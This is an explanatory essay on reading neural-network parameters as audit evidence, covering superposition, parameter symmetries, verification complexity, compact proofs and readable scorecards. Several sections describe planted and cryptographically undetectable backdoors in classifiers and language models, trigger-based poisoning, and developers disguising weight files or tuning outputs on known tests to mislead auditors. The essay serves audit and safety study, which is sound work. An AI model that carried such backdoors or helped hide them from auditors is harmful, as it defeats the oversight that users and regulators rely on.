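# Reading Model Parameters as Audit Evidence: Methods and Limits

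## Model parameters, and what an audit would need from them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs fit the data or earn a high reward, and after that they stay fixed. These constants are the model's parameters, which most people in the field also call weights. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, similarly defines a model weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The rest of that process depends on the network's architecture, which specifies how many layers it has, how many units each layer contains, and what arithmetic connects them.

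A model's architecture and parameters together determine what it computes on every possible input. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, starts from this fact and asks why researchers do not simply learn to go from the weights to an interpretation. But a complete specification may still be unreadable. The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* compares a trained network to a compiled program, which runs correctly but looks like noise, except that the network never had source code. For an auditor, parameters are readable if a person or a program can tell from them what the model will do on inputs it has not yet run on.

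The forward pass is the computation that turns an input into an output. In the simplest networks, each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by its weights, adds a constant (its bias) and puts the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, called the unit's activation, is passed to the next layer. Activations change with every input, but the network's parameters, which are its weights and biases, stay fixed. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained small networks to play Atari games. Each network takes in 128 numbers, passes them through two layers of 64 units and outputs 18 scores, one for each possible action. With one weight per connection and one bias per unit, each network has 13,586 parameters.

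### A score with one hidden unit

Take a score with two yes/no inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no:

s = 3·x1 − 2·x2

A reader can get everything from the two coefficients. A yes on x1 adds 3 to the score and a yes on x2 subtracts 2, regardless of the other input. A reader can check the claim that x2 never raises the score by looking at its coefficient's sign.

Now add a third input and one hidden unit, that is, a unit between the inputs and the output:

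s = 3·x1 − 2·x2 − 5·max(0, x2 + x3 − 1)

| x2 | x3 | x2 + x3 − 1 | Hidden unit | Score if x1 = 0 | Score if x1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −7 | −4 |

The penalty of 5 applies only when x2 and x3 are both 1. No single coefficient shows this, so an auditor has to work through the unit to know which function the file contains. Outside the unit, x3 has no coefficient, so someone reading only the list of direct effects would conclude that it does not matter. The −5 gives the size of the penalty but not when it applies. That condition depends on the bias of −1 together with the other parameters. If the bias were 0, x2 and x3 would each lower the output by 5 separately, with no joint effect. If it were −2, the unit would never switch on for any yes/no input.

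Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, built a smooth version of this into simulated data on patients with bleeding around the brain. They added the term 1.6·σ(a)·σ(b) to the log-odds of death, where a and b are laboratory values between 0 and 10, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2(x − 5))) rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around x = 5. The term is about 1.59 when both values are 8, but about 0.004 when one is 8 and the other is 2.

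The same construction works for any number of inputs. A unit that adds up twenty yes/no inputs and subtracts 19 switches on only if all twenty are 1, which is one combination in 1,048,576. Someone testing the model on random inputs should expect to need about a million tries to see the effect once, but could find the twenty weights of 1 and the bias of −19 by opening the file. This is why weight reading, the attempt to infer what a model does from its parameter values without running it, is attractive. Atkinson argues that in real models, too, methods that depend on a chosen set of inputs can miss behaviour that only a rare combination triggers, and that the weights could, at least in theory, help to find it.

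### Why the same inspection fails on large networks

Working through a thousand hidden units one at a time is impractical. For any given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off, and each combination gives its own linear formula. A thousand units allow up to 2^1000 combinations, although many never occur. In deeper layers, a unit's inputs are the outputs of other units, so the condition for it to switch on depends on which of those units are on. Training also doesn't particularly favor keeping the penalty for x2 and x3 in one unit. Five hundred units might each contribute −0.01 while also serving other purposes.

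Different parameter values can also produce the same network behaviour. Atkinson notes that swapping neurons (another word for units) along with their weights leaves the behaviour unchanged. ReLU networks also allow rescaling. For example, −5·max(0, x2 + x3 − 1) equals −2.5·max(0, 2·x2 + 2·x3 − 2) for every input. So a large weight does not by itself show that a connection is important.

Another obstacle is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is some property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as the language of a text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by an Anthropic team, demonstrated the effect in small ReLU networks. Under superposition, the features cannot each have their own neuron, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours and two dimensions. Suppose two neurons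 represent red as (1, 0), green as (−0.5, 0.87) and blue as (−0.5, −0.87), three directions at equal angles. The reading for a colour is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the matching number in that colour's pair. If only red is present, the readings are 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others, and max(0, ·) sets the negative readings to 0. If red and green are present together, each is read at half strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel and every reading is 0.

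The scheme works as long as few features are active at once. In the toy experiments that *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reviews, networks represented more features as each feature became rarer. This makes the weights harder to interpret. The first neuron has a non-zero weight for all three colours, so it has no single clear meaning. Red and green also have a connection of −0.5 that serves no useful function. Such connections are called interference weights, and they complicate any direct reading of ordinary trained networks.

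How much of this carries over to large models is less certain than the frequent use of the word "superposition" suggests. The Anthropic team itself said it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), which moves from storing features in superposition to computing with them, describes the number of features that models actually use as poorly understood.

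### Three uses of a weight file

One can look at the numbers in a weight file, compute on them without giving the model any input, or run the model. Experiments on weight reading differ mainly in which of these they allow.

To inspect the parameters, Kundu prints them as text. Each line lists one input unit's weights to every unit of the next layer, and the biases follow on a separate line. One Atari network takes roughly 36,000 to 63,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), depending on the number format. In the more compact format, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, would take about two billion tokens. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) uses a strict form of this set-up, in which Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 received the complete weights of small image classifiers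 as text, with no tools, no memory and no way to run the networks.

Static analysis means computing on the parameters without running the model on inputs. In the worked score, an analyst can see that x2 + x3 − 1 never exceeds 1 for yes/no inputs, so the penalty never exceeds 5. This establishes the limit for all eight input combinations without trying any of them. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, analysts multiply weight matrices from different layers to find out which parts pass information to which. In one experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), two language models could use Python to analyse a game-playing network's weights, but were instructed not to run the network, or any of its layers, on inputs.

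Researchers usually study a model by running it, recording activations, intervening on units and watching the output. This also requires the weight file, so the result is easily described as weight reading. In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could "natively" read and write neural network weights. Goworek and colleagues relay Matthew Honnibal's objection that only three of the experiments worked from raw weights alone, and that every experiment on a language model used Python and, for one model, forward passes. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* cautions that the models Astra examined were thousands of times smaller than Astra.

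The boundaries are somewhat blurred, because a reader who has only the parameter values can still attempt a forward pass by doing the arithmetic unaided. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to do this for a tiny one-layer transformer that sorts inputs into ten classes, and the language model's performance stalled at 45%. The paper attributes the difficulty to composing the steps, since the model had all the weights it needed. For similar reasons, Liu and Yang tested three conditions separately: the weights in the prompt with no tools, a calculator holding the weights and a prediction function, and a calculator with only the prediction function.

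An auditor with only the prediction function has black-box access, which is permission to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access covers the parameters, the activations and the gradients (which measure how the output would shift if a given number changed slightly), usually with permission to run and fine-tune the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes several levels of access in between, and evaluators and regulators work with various of them. White-box access permits all three uses of the file, so arguing for it is not the same as arguing that anyone can read weights.

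Auditors look for backdoors, weight differences and adapters, among other things. A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. For example, Goworek and colleagues trained small language models to produce gibberish when the input contained the keyword SUDO in angle brackets. A weight difference is the result of subtracting the original model's parameters from those of a version with further training (fine-tuning). An adapter is a small set of added parameters that changes a model's behaviour without changing the original weights. It is often the product of two thin matrices, so a rank-8 adapter for a 1,000 × 1,000 block of weights needs 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

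### Claims, and what counts as evidence for them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organisation meets the relevant standards. The audits it proposes cover whole companies, but parameters are most directly relevant to claims about the model. The evidence needed to test those claims varies considerably.

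An auditor can check the claim "this is the approved model" by comparing its parameter file with the approved one, number by number, without understanding either file. The claim "it has no backdoor" is much harder to verify because it covers every input, including those nobody has thought of. Tests can disprove it by finding a working trigger, but they can't prove it, however many the model passes.

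The claim "It does not treat group G worse" cannot be checked from the parameters alone. Let x3 in the worked score mark membership of G. Its direct coefficient is zero, yet members with x2 = 1 score 5 points lower than otherwise identical non-members. If 10% of members have x2 = 1, the average penalty across the group is 0.5 points, and if 60% do, it is 3. The parameters determine the size of the penalty and when it applies, but the share of members affected has to come from population data, and someone still has to decide what "worse" means.

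Evidence for any such claim should be faithful to the model, cover the same behaviour as the claim, have a known false-alarm rate and be repeatable. It should also apply to the system in use and hold up even if the developer wants to hide something.

A reader can give the right answer without being faithful to the parameters. In the image-classifier experiment, Claude named CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, for networks trained on CIFAR-10, but it gave the same answer for networks trained on pictures of fast food. Its correct answers are therefore weak evidence that it was reading the parameters. An experimenter can check for this with a shuffled-weight control, which means scrambling the parameter values and asking again. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on them.

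Black-box testing is weakest in coverage. Casper and colleagues argue that a model has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it completely from queries alone, and that black-box tests are unreliable for finding backdoors and other failures that typical test sets miss. Reading the weights does not automatically solve this problem, because even an accurate account of one layer does not explain what the other layers do with its output.

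Measuring a method's false-alarm rate requires testing it on models without the flaw. Liu and Yang included networks with no planted relationship, and Astra with a calculator raised no false alarms in 21 runs. That is encouraging, but with so few runs, the 95% interval they use elsewhere in their paper would still extend to about 15%. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when flaws are rare. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a test catches every backdoor but also flags 5% of clean models, about 50 of every 51 flagged models will be clean.

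Language models have struggled to produce repeatable results when reading weights. When Liu and Yang had Astra read a network of 3,457 weights without tools, its estimates of the planted interaction ranged from zero to 2.39 times the true strength across three runs of the same test, so a single run could have led to very different conclusions. To address the same concern, Kundu made several attempts per network in most tests and wrote the grading rules before each experiment.

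Audit evidence is less reliable when the developer has something to hide. Casper and colleagues point out that developers who know the black-box tests can adjust the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Developers could also disguise a weight file, since swapping and rescaling neurons changes the numbers but not the model's behaviour. A method that recognises surface patterns in the file could then fail. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades evidence partly by whether tampering would be detectable, and gives the whole audit the grade of its weakest part. Brundage and colleagues reserve their highest assurance level for audits that can rule out material deception by the company, and consider that level not yet feasible.

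Finally, a finding about a weight file may not hold for the product that people use. The product may add an adapter, filters on inputs and outputs, or software that lets the model act on other systems, and the developer may later replace the model. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a component in isolation as if it were the whole. They want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to lapse when those conditions change. A digital fingerprint of the file can establish which parameters the auditor examined, but the auditor needs evidence from the running system to show that the product uses the same ones.

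## What theory and proof say about inferring behaviour from parameters

A model's parameters and architecture together determine its input-output behaviour. For a language model, they give the probability of every next token, and the random draw among those tokens comes from outside. With enough time, anyone could run the network on every possible input and record the results, but this is practical only for very small networks. A transformer that takes four numbers between 0 and 63 has 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, while a language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4699. An auditor who can't predict behaviour from the parameters therefore has all the necessary information, but is limited by how the parameters encode the function and how much computation it takes to extract an answer.

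### Many files for one function

Multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights by a positive factor c and dividing its output weight by c leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, because a·max(0, w·x) = (a/c)·max(0, c·w·x). For example, 3·max(0, 2x) equals 1·max(0, 6x) for every x. A single ReLU unit therefore has infinitely many equivalent settings. Rescaling can change the size of a weight but not its sign, because a negative factor changes the unit's output. With c = −1, 3·max(0, 2x) becomes −3·max(0, −2x), which is 0 for positive x instead of 6x.

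Reordering the hidden units within a layer gives more equivalent versions of a network. A layer of 32 units has 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10^35 possible orders, and Kundu's Atari networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units each, have (64!)², or about 10^178.

*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) collects such symmetries under one definition. A change ρ to the parameters θ is an invariance if f(ρ(θ); x) = f(θ; x) for every input x, and all parameter settings connected by such changes represent the same function. One of its examples is adding the same constant to every score that enters a softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. Standard attention layers have another symmetry, because two of their matrices, Q and K, affect the output only through the product QKᵀ. A developer could therefore replace Q with QA and Kᵀ with A⁻¹Kᵀ, for any invertible matrix A, without changing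 any output.

Because of these symmetries, an auditor can't attach a meaning to a single raw value. Unit numbers are also arbitrary, so unit 17 in one file may be unit 4 in another. If a model's file doesn't match the approved one, the auditor can't conclude from this alone that the model behaves differently.

An auditor can still make claims about quantities that all the versions share, such as the product of the incoming and outgoing weights, which is 6 in both versions above. If the unit has a bias, the point at which it switches on is also fixed. For example, max(0, 2x − 2) and max(0, 6x − 6) both switch on at x = 1. An analyst can also put files into a standard form before reading them, for instance by scaling every unit's incoming weights to the same length and then sorting the units. Han and colleagues describe algorithms that match the units of two independently trained networks to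 merge the networks. Symmetries are therefore mostly a nuisance for an auditor, much as renamed variables are for someone reading code.

Some equivalent networks differ by more than rescaling and reordering, though. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a running example with two hidden ReLU units whose output always equals its input. One such network computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. To find out whether two files compute the same function, one could join them into a single network that outputs their difference and check whether that output is ever nonzero. The check has to cover all inputs, and such checks can be hard even when every parameter is easy to interpret.

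### Checking a property for every input

Verification means settling such questions by proof. In its basic form, someone supplies a network, a range for its inputs and a condition on its outputs, and asks whether any input in the range produces an output that meets the condition. Katz and colleagues argued that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of yes/no problems where a "yes" comes with a certificate that is quick to check. Here the certificate is the input, which anyone can check by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

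The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find true/false values that satisfy all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single hidden unit can evaluate a clause:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

y is 0 if all three terms are 0, and exactly 1 if any of them is 1. A negated term such as "not C" is written as 1 − C. The network's output is the sum of the clauses' values, so for a puzzle with n clauses it reaches n only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A quick way of telling whether the output can reach n would therefore give a quick way of solving any such puzzle.

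Every weight in this network is 1 or −1, and a reader can say exactly what each unit is for, so the network is very clear by the usual standards of interpretability. Predicting its output for one given input is easy, but nobody knows a fast general method for telling whether any input makes the output reach n. Even a full explanation of the parts doesn't settle what the network does across all inputs.

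The original proof had gaps. The puzzle needs inputs of 0 or 1, but a network also accepts everything in between, and if every input is 0.5, each clause adds up to 1.5 and counts as satisfied, whatever the puzzle. Katz and colleagues added an expression to exclude the middle values, but as printed, its value at x = 0.5 is 0, which falls within the range they allow. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange repair flaws in both halves of the argument but find no reason to doubt the result. The journal version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with just one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (a negative one, zero and a positive one). According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), verification is also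 NP-complete for deep networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and layers at most four units wide, although it becomes easy at a width of one.

An auditor usually wants to establish the opposite, that the output is acceptable for every input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classifies this form of the question as coNP-complete. A single bad input is enough to disprove the claim, and anyone can check it, but if no bad input exists, there may be no short proof of that. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't avoid the problem, because even estimating a network's worst-case output to within a small fixed error is NP-hard.

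### Ordinary networks and the worst case

These theorems concern the worst network in a class, so a method could still be fast on nearly every network people train and slow only on those that encode hard puzzles. Katz and colleagues give some evidence that such a method is possible. They applied their verifier, Reluplex, to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. Trying every on/off combination would mean checking up to 2^300 cases per network. Reluplex instead writes the network as linear equations and inequalities, lets some ReLU units temporarily take values that break the max(0, ·) rule, and repairs them one by one. It splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only if the repairs keep failing. Many units never needed splitting, and the researchers proved several properties, including that the system always reports "clear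 of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

Later tools are either complete verifiers, which always reach an answer but may need exponential time, or incomplete ones, which replace the exact network with a looser approximation and sometimes can't decide (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). An annual competition compares the tools on common hardware for speed and the size of problem they can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round.

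*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that no exact verifier can be fast for every starting network, even on average over small random changes to its parameters, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. The proof uses networks that encode logic puzzles, with four ReLU units per clause, and adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 (about 0.0005) to every parameter. The gap between a safe and an unsafe answer and the combined effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, but the effect of the noise almost always stays smaller than the gap. With at least 64 clauses, the noise leaves the answer unchanged more than 99.96% of the time. Soltanalian states that this doesn't make typical trained networks hard to verify. It only removes one general reason for expecting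 them to be easy, which is that hard networks might depend on exactly tuned parameters that the randomness of training would disrupt.

An experiment with small networks produced less encouraging results than the aircraft networks did. The experimenters trained each network in the ordinary way, by gradient descent, to accept 16 secret binary strings and reject all others, and then tried to recover the secrets. Their search methods changed a candidate string bit by bit to raise the network's output, sometimes starting from strings read off the weights. Each search used about 2% of the computation needed to try every string.

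When the "no" examples in training were random strings, the best method recovered on average at least 9.5 of the 16 secrets at every depth, up to three hidden layers. The experimenters then trained networks on near misses as well, which were secrets with a few bits flipped. Recovery stayed high with one hidden layer, between 12.75 and 16, but fell to between 0.25 and 4.25 with two or three. In one type of three-layer network, the best method found 0.5 secrets on average, while random guessing with the same budget would have found about 0.3. Training on near misses makes the search difficult because an almost correct string no longer raises the network's output, so the search can't use the output to get closer to a secret.

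The experimenters also trained a transformer on thousands of such networks to guess the secrets directly from the weights. For three-layer networks with 64-bit secrets, its 16 best guesses included 1.82 of the secrets on average. Bit-by-bit search from strings found in the first layer's weights recovered 1.68. Searches that didn't start from the weights recovered practically none, so reading the weights helped, but only a little.

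Nobody designed these networks to hide anything, so the result is more relevant to audits than one from a puzzle network. The methods tried so far fail, but the result doesn't prove that all methods must. Random strings are also an unfavourable case because they contain no pattern to find, and an auditor who has the training data can look the secrets up there. The result still shows that ordinary training doesn't by itself make rare behaviour easy to recover from a parameter file.

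Verification also requires the property to be stated mathematically. For the aircraft networks, one such property is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays at or below 1,500 if the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away, the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less. "The model doesn't deceive its users" has no such formulation, so even a faster verifier couldn't check it.

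### Backdoors that efficient inspection cannot find

Worst cases matter again if the developer may be dishonest, because someone may have built one on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's test data, but the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. The paper defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the classifier. An inspector with unlimited time could still find the backdoor, so the theorem is consistent with the parameter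 file being complete.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two kinds of undetectability. The first applies to any classifier, but only hides the backdoor from an inspector with black-box access. Assuming that secure digital signatures exist, such an inspector can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even if they can query both. The result doesn't cover inspectors who can read the weights.

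The white-box result is stronger but covers much narrower classes of model. It applies to random Fourier features, an older method for training classifiers, and to a comparable ReLU network with one hidden layer. In both, the hidden layer consists of random numbers and training fits only the weights after it. The inspector may see the architecture, all the weights, the training data and even the random numbers the trainer claims to have used. For random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. For the ReLU networks, it assumes that finding a fully connected group of points hidden in a large random graph is hard. Both assumptions are standard in theoretical computer science but unproven.

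The hidden weights in these models are supposed to look like noise, so an inspector expects no structure that a disguised backdoor could disturb. The weights of a language model trained by gradient descent do have structure, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow the same kind of backdoor. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that backdoors in current language models are undetectable, but it does refute the general principle that full access to the parameters is always enough to rule out a backdoor.

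The theorem also limits who can certify robustness. Suppose honest training in one of these classes produced classifiers that are robust to small changes in the input. In the backdoored version, every input has a small change that flips the answer. A fast procedure that could prove the honest classifiers robust would fail on the backdoored ones, so it would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out.

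Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process instead. The client could supply the random numbers, or require a proof that the trainer drew them correctly and then followed the agreed algorithm. This takes much more computation than the training itself, and it only works if the client already knows which algorithm to ask for. They also show that the signature-based backdoors can survive some further training by the client. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the client knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

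*Unelicitable backdoors via cryptographic transformer circuits*, a 2024 paper by Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, describes backdoors in transformer language models. As *Weight Oracles* summarises the result, no polynomial-time method can trigger the backdoor without the attacker's secret. This holds even with white-box access, assuming the underlying cryptography is secure. An important qualification is that the attacker writes the relevant weights directly instead of obtaining them by training.

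Unelicitable is not the same as undetectable. An auditor might notice that part of the network has no plausible purpose, or looks unlike anything training produces, and refuse to approve the model on that ground. What the auditor couldn't do is find out which inputs trigger it. Nor could red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour, however many inputs they tried within any realistic budget. (How well actual detectors do on planted backdoors is a separate, empirical matter.)

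Whether a backdoor can be hidden cryptographically depends on how it gets into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only poison the training data, by adding examples whose labels depend on a secret rule. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training procedure and obtain the rule too. If the rule is so cryptographically strong that nobody can learn it from examples, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails. Using a hidden key doesn't change this, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

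Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one condition, the secret rule was whether the number at one position in a list of 16 was in the upper half of its range. After training on 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models applied the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders given the same number of examples recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other condition, the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. The backdoored models classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, but on new examples both they and the defenders performed at chance.

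This result is encouraging about poisoned data, but an auditor who has only a weight file can make little direct use of it. The defender in the theorem has labelled examples of triggers, and obtaining those is often the whole difficulty. Kaneko also let defenders produce their own examples with an existing method for guessing triggers from the model. That worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings and needed somewhat more examples for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also excludes attackers who write weights directly or control the randomness of training, and according to Kaneko every known cryptographic backdoor uses a route of that sort. So, judging by the theory, an auditor may learn more about the risk of a hidden backdoor by finding out who could edit the file, and how, than by examining the weights for longer.

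### Proofs computed from the weights

An analyst can still sometimes prove something useful about a particular network from its weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer that reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. It has one layer, one attention head and, by the dimensions they give, 8,320 parameters. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and average accuracy was 99.92%.

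The researchers first worked out how the network solves the task. They multiplied its weight matrices together and found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to into the output. If the input is 9, 10, 3, 5, the 10 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the 9 and thousands of times as much as the 3, so the network outputs 10.

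A proof has two parts: a general argument that a calculation on the weights never gives a result higher than the true accuracy, for any network with this architecture, and a record of that calculation on the network in question. If the analysts have misunderstood the network, the result is too low to be useful, but it can't be too high. This is an advantage over other kinds of interpretability evidence, where a wrong explanation can look convincing.

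It is difficult to make a proof both short and tight. At one extreme, proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. At the other, running the network on all 16.8 million inputs gives the exact figure. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies, most of them between these extremes, and measured proof length in arithmetic operations. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof strategy | Operations (approx.) | Accuracy it guarantees |
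|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Treat the paths through the network separately ("cubic") | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Also use the fact that attention grows with the number ("sub-cubic") | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified direct path from input to output | 2^21 | 63.3% |
| The same, but with a standard bound on the simplification error | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

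The cubic proof relies on the attention head computing a weighted average. If the network is right on every simpler sequence formed from a given sequence's largest number, its last number and at most one of its other numbers, then it is also right on the given sequence. The proof therefore takes about four million times less computation than running the network on every sequence, and the guarantee drops by less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation by a further factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 percentage points.

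The guarantee drops because a short proof has to treat parts of the network separately and assume the worst case for each. Suppose a score is f + g, and both depend on a number y. When y = 0, f is 0 and g is 10; when y = 1, f is 10 and g is 0. The sum is always 10, but taking the minimum of f and of g separately guarantees only 0. An analyst who understands how g depends on y can move that dependence into f before taking the minimum, and so recover the 10. Roughly the same trick accounts for the difference between 70.2% and 34.9% in the table. More generally, Gross and colleagues found that proofs based on a more accurate account of the network gave tighter bounds, even when the proofs were the same length.

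The researchers had to treat anything they couldn't explain as noise with the worst possible effect. Worst-case errors add up quickly. A thousand independent errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but in the worst case they add up to 10. In one strategy, the researchers simplified each of several matrices before multiplying them. The individual errors were small, but the worst-case bound on the product's error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in real networks. If so, better interpretability alone won't solve the problem. They suggest that future work might replace strict proof with estimates of what typically happens.

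Later work has extended the method to new tasks more than to larger networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to small networks that learn to combine operations such as rearrangements of four or five objects. A more complete explanation led to tighter bounds from shorter proofs, so the bounds also helped researchers choose objectively between competing explanations. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied networks that add numbers and wrap around at a fixed limit, as a clock does. Earlier researchers had explained most of such a network, but they either left one layer as a black box or described it by listing its response to every input, which provides no compression.

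All these proofs depended on people writing an argument for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) is an attempt to automate this step, mainly on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activations of several layers with a single list of features. In principle, one fixed recipe can turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes. The recipe bounds the error layer by layer:

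error after layer l ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error in layer l

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.1, the error bounds after the first four layers are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5, and the bound roughly doubles with every further layer.

The resulting guarantee was empty for the whole model, though not within a single MLP layer, the part of a transformer that resembles the hidden layers described earlier. Much of the error came from features that acted on the same neuron at once, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for such overlaps. The largest feature's average share of the activity at a neuron rose from 30% to 80%, while the crosscoder's error in reconstructing the model's activations rose by only 20%. That may help future proofs, but according to the paper, the procedure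 isn't yet practical for large models. This approach can't yet provide a useful guarantee for an entire language model, even a small one.

A successful proof is very strong audit evidence for the claim it covers. Anyone can repeat the calculation on the file, and a correct proof can't certify a false number, even if the developer wants to deceive the auditor. But the claim is narrow. The certificate of Gross and colleagues covers average accuracy when all sequences of four numbers are equally likely. If users enter some sequences much more often than others, the figure doesn't apply to them, although the researchers can adapt the method to other distributions.

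A guarantee of 95.31% average accuracy also allows the network to be wrong on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and it doesn't identify them. A backdoor could affect only a single sequence. To rule that out, the auditor would need a proof that holds for every input, which brings back the verification problem. Both kinds of proof require a definition of the right answer. That definition is trivial when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has written a comparable one for most of what people ask of a language model.

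## Experiments with people who read simple models

Some models have so few parameters, each attached to a named input, that a person can work out any prediction by hand. A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. A scorecard does the same with small whole numbers, called points. A generalized additive model (GAM) also adds up one contribution per input, but it uses a curve instead of a coefficient, so predicted risk might rise with age up to 60 and then level off. If people struggle to use parameters like these, they are unlikely to do better with the parameters of a neural network.

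Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a five-line scorecard for the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of release. Four lines add a point each, including one for being 18 to 24 years old at release, and the fifth subtracts a point for being 40 or older. A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, and each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If someone's arrest record is worth one point, the risk is 73.1% at age 22, 50% at 30 and 26.9% at 45. A reader can see how much age matters and that the card doesn't include race.

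### The case for readable models

Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use simple models they can read instead of a black box with an explanation attached. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. A perfect imitation could replace the black box. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about the black box's output for some people, and nobody knows which people.

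An imitation can also match the outputs while using different inputs. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that the tool was racially biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data. Anyone with the COMPAS formula could check whether it uses race.

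COMPAS also needs more than 130 items of information per person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. A list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

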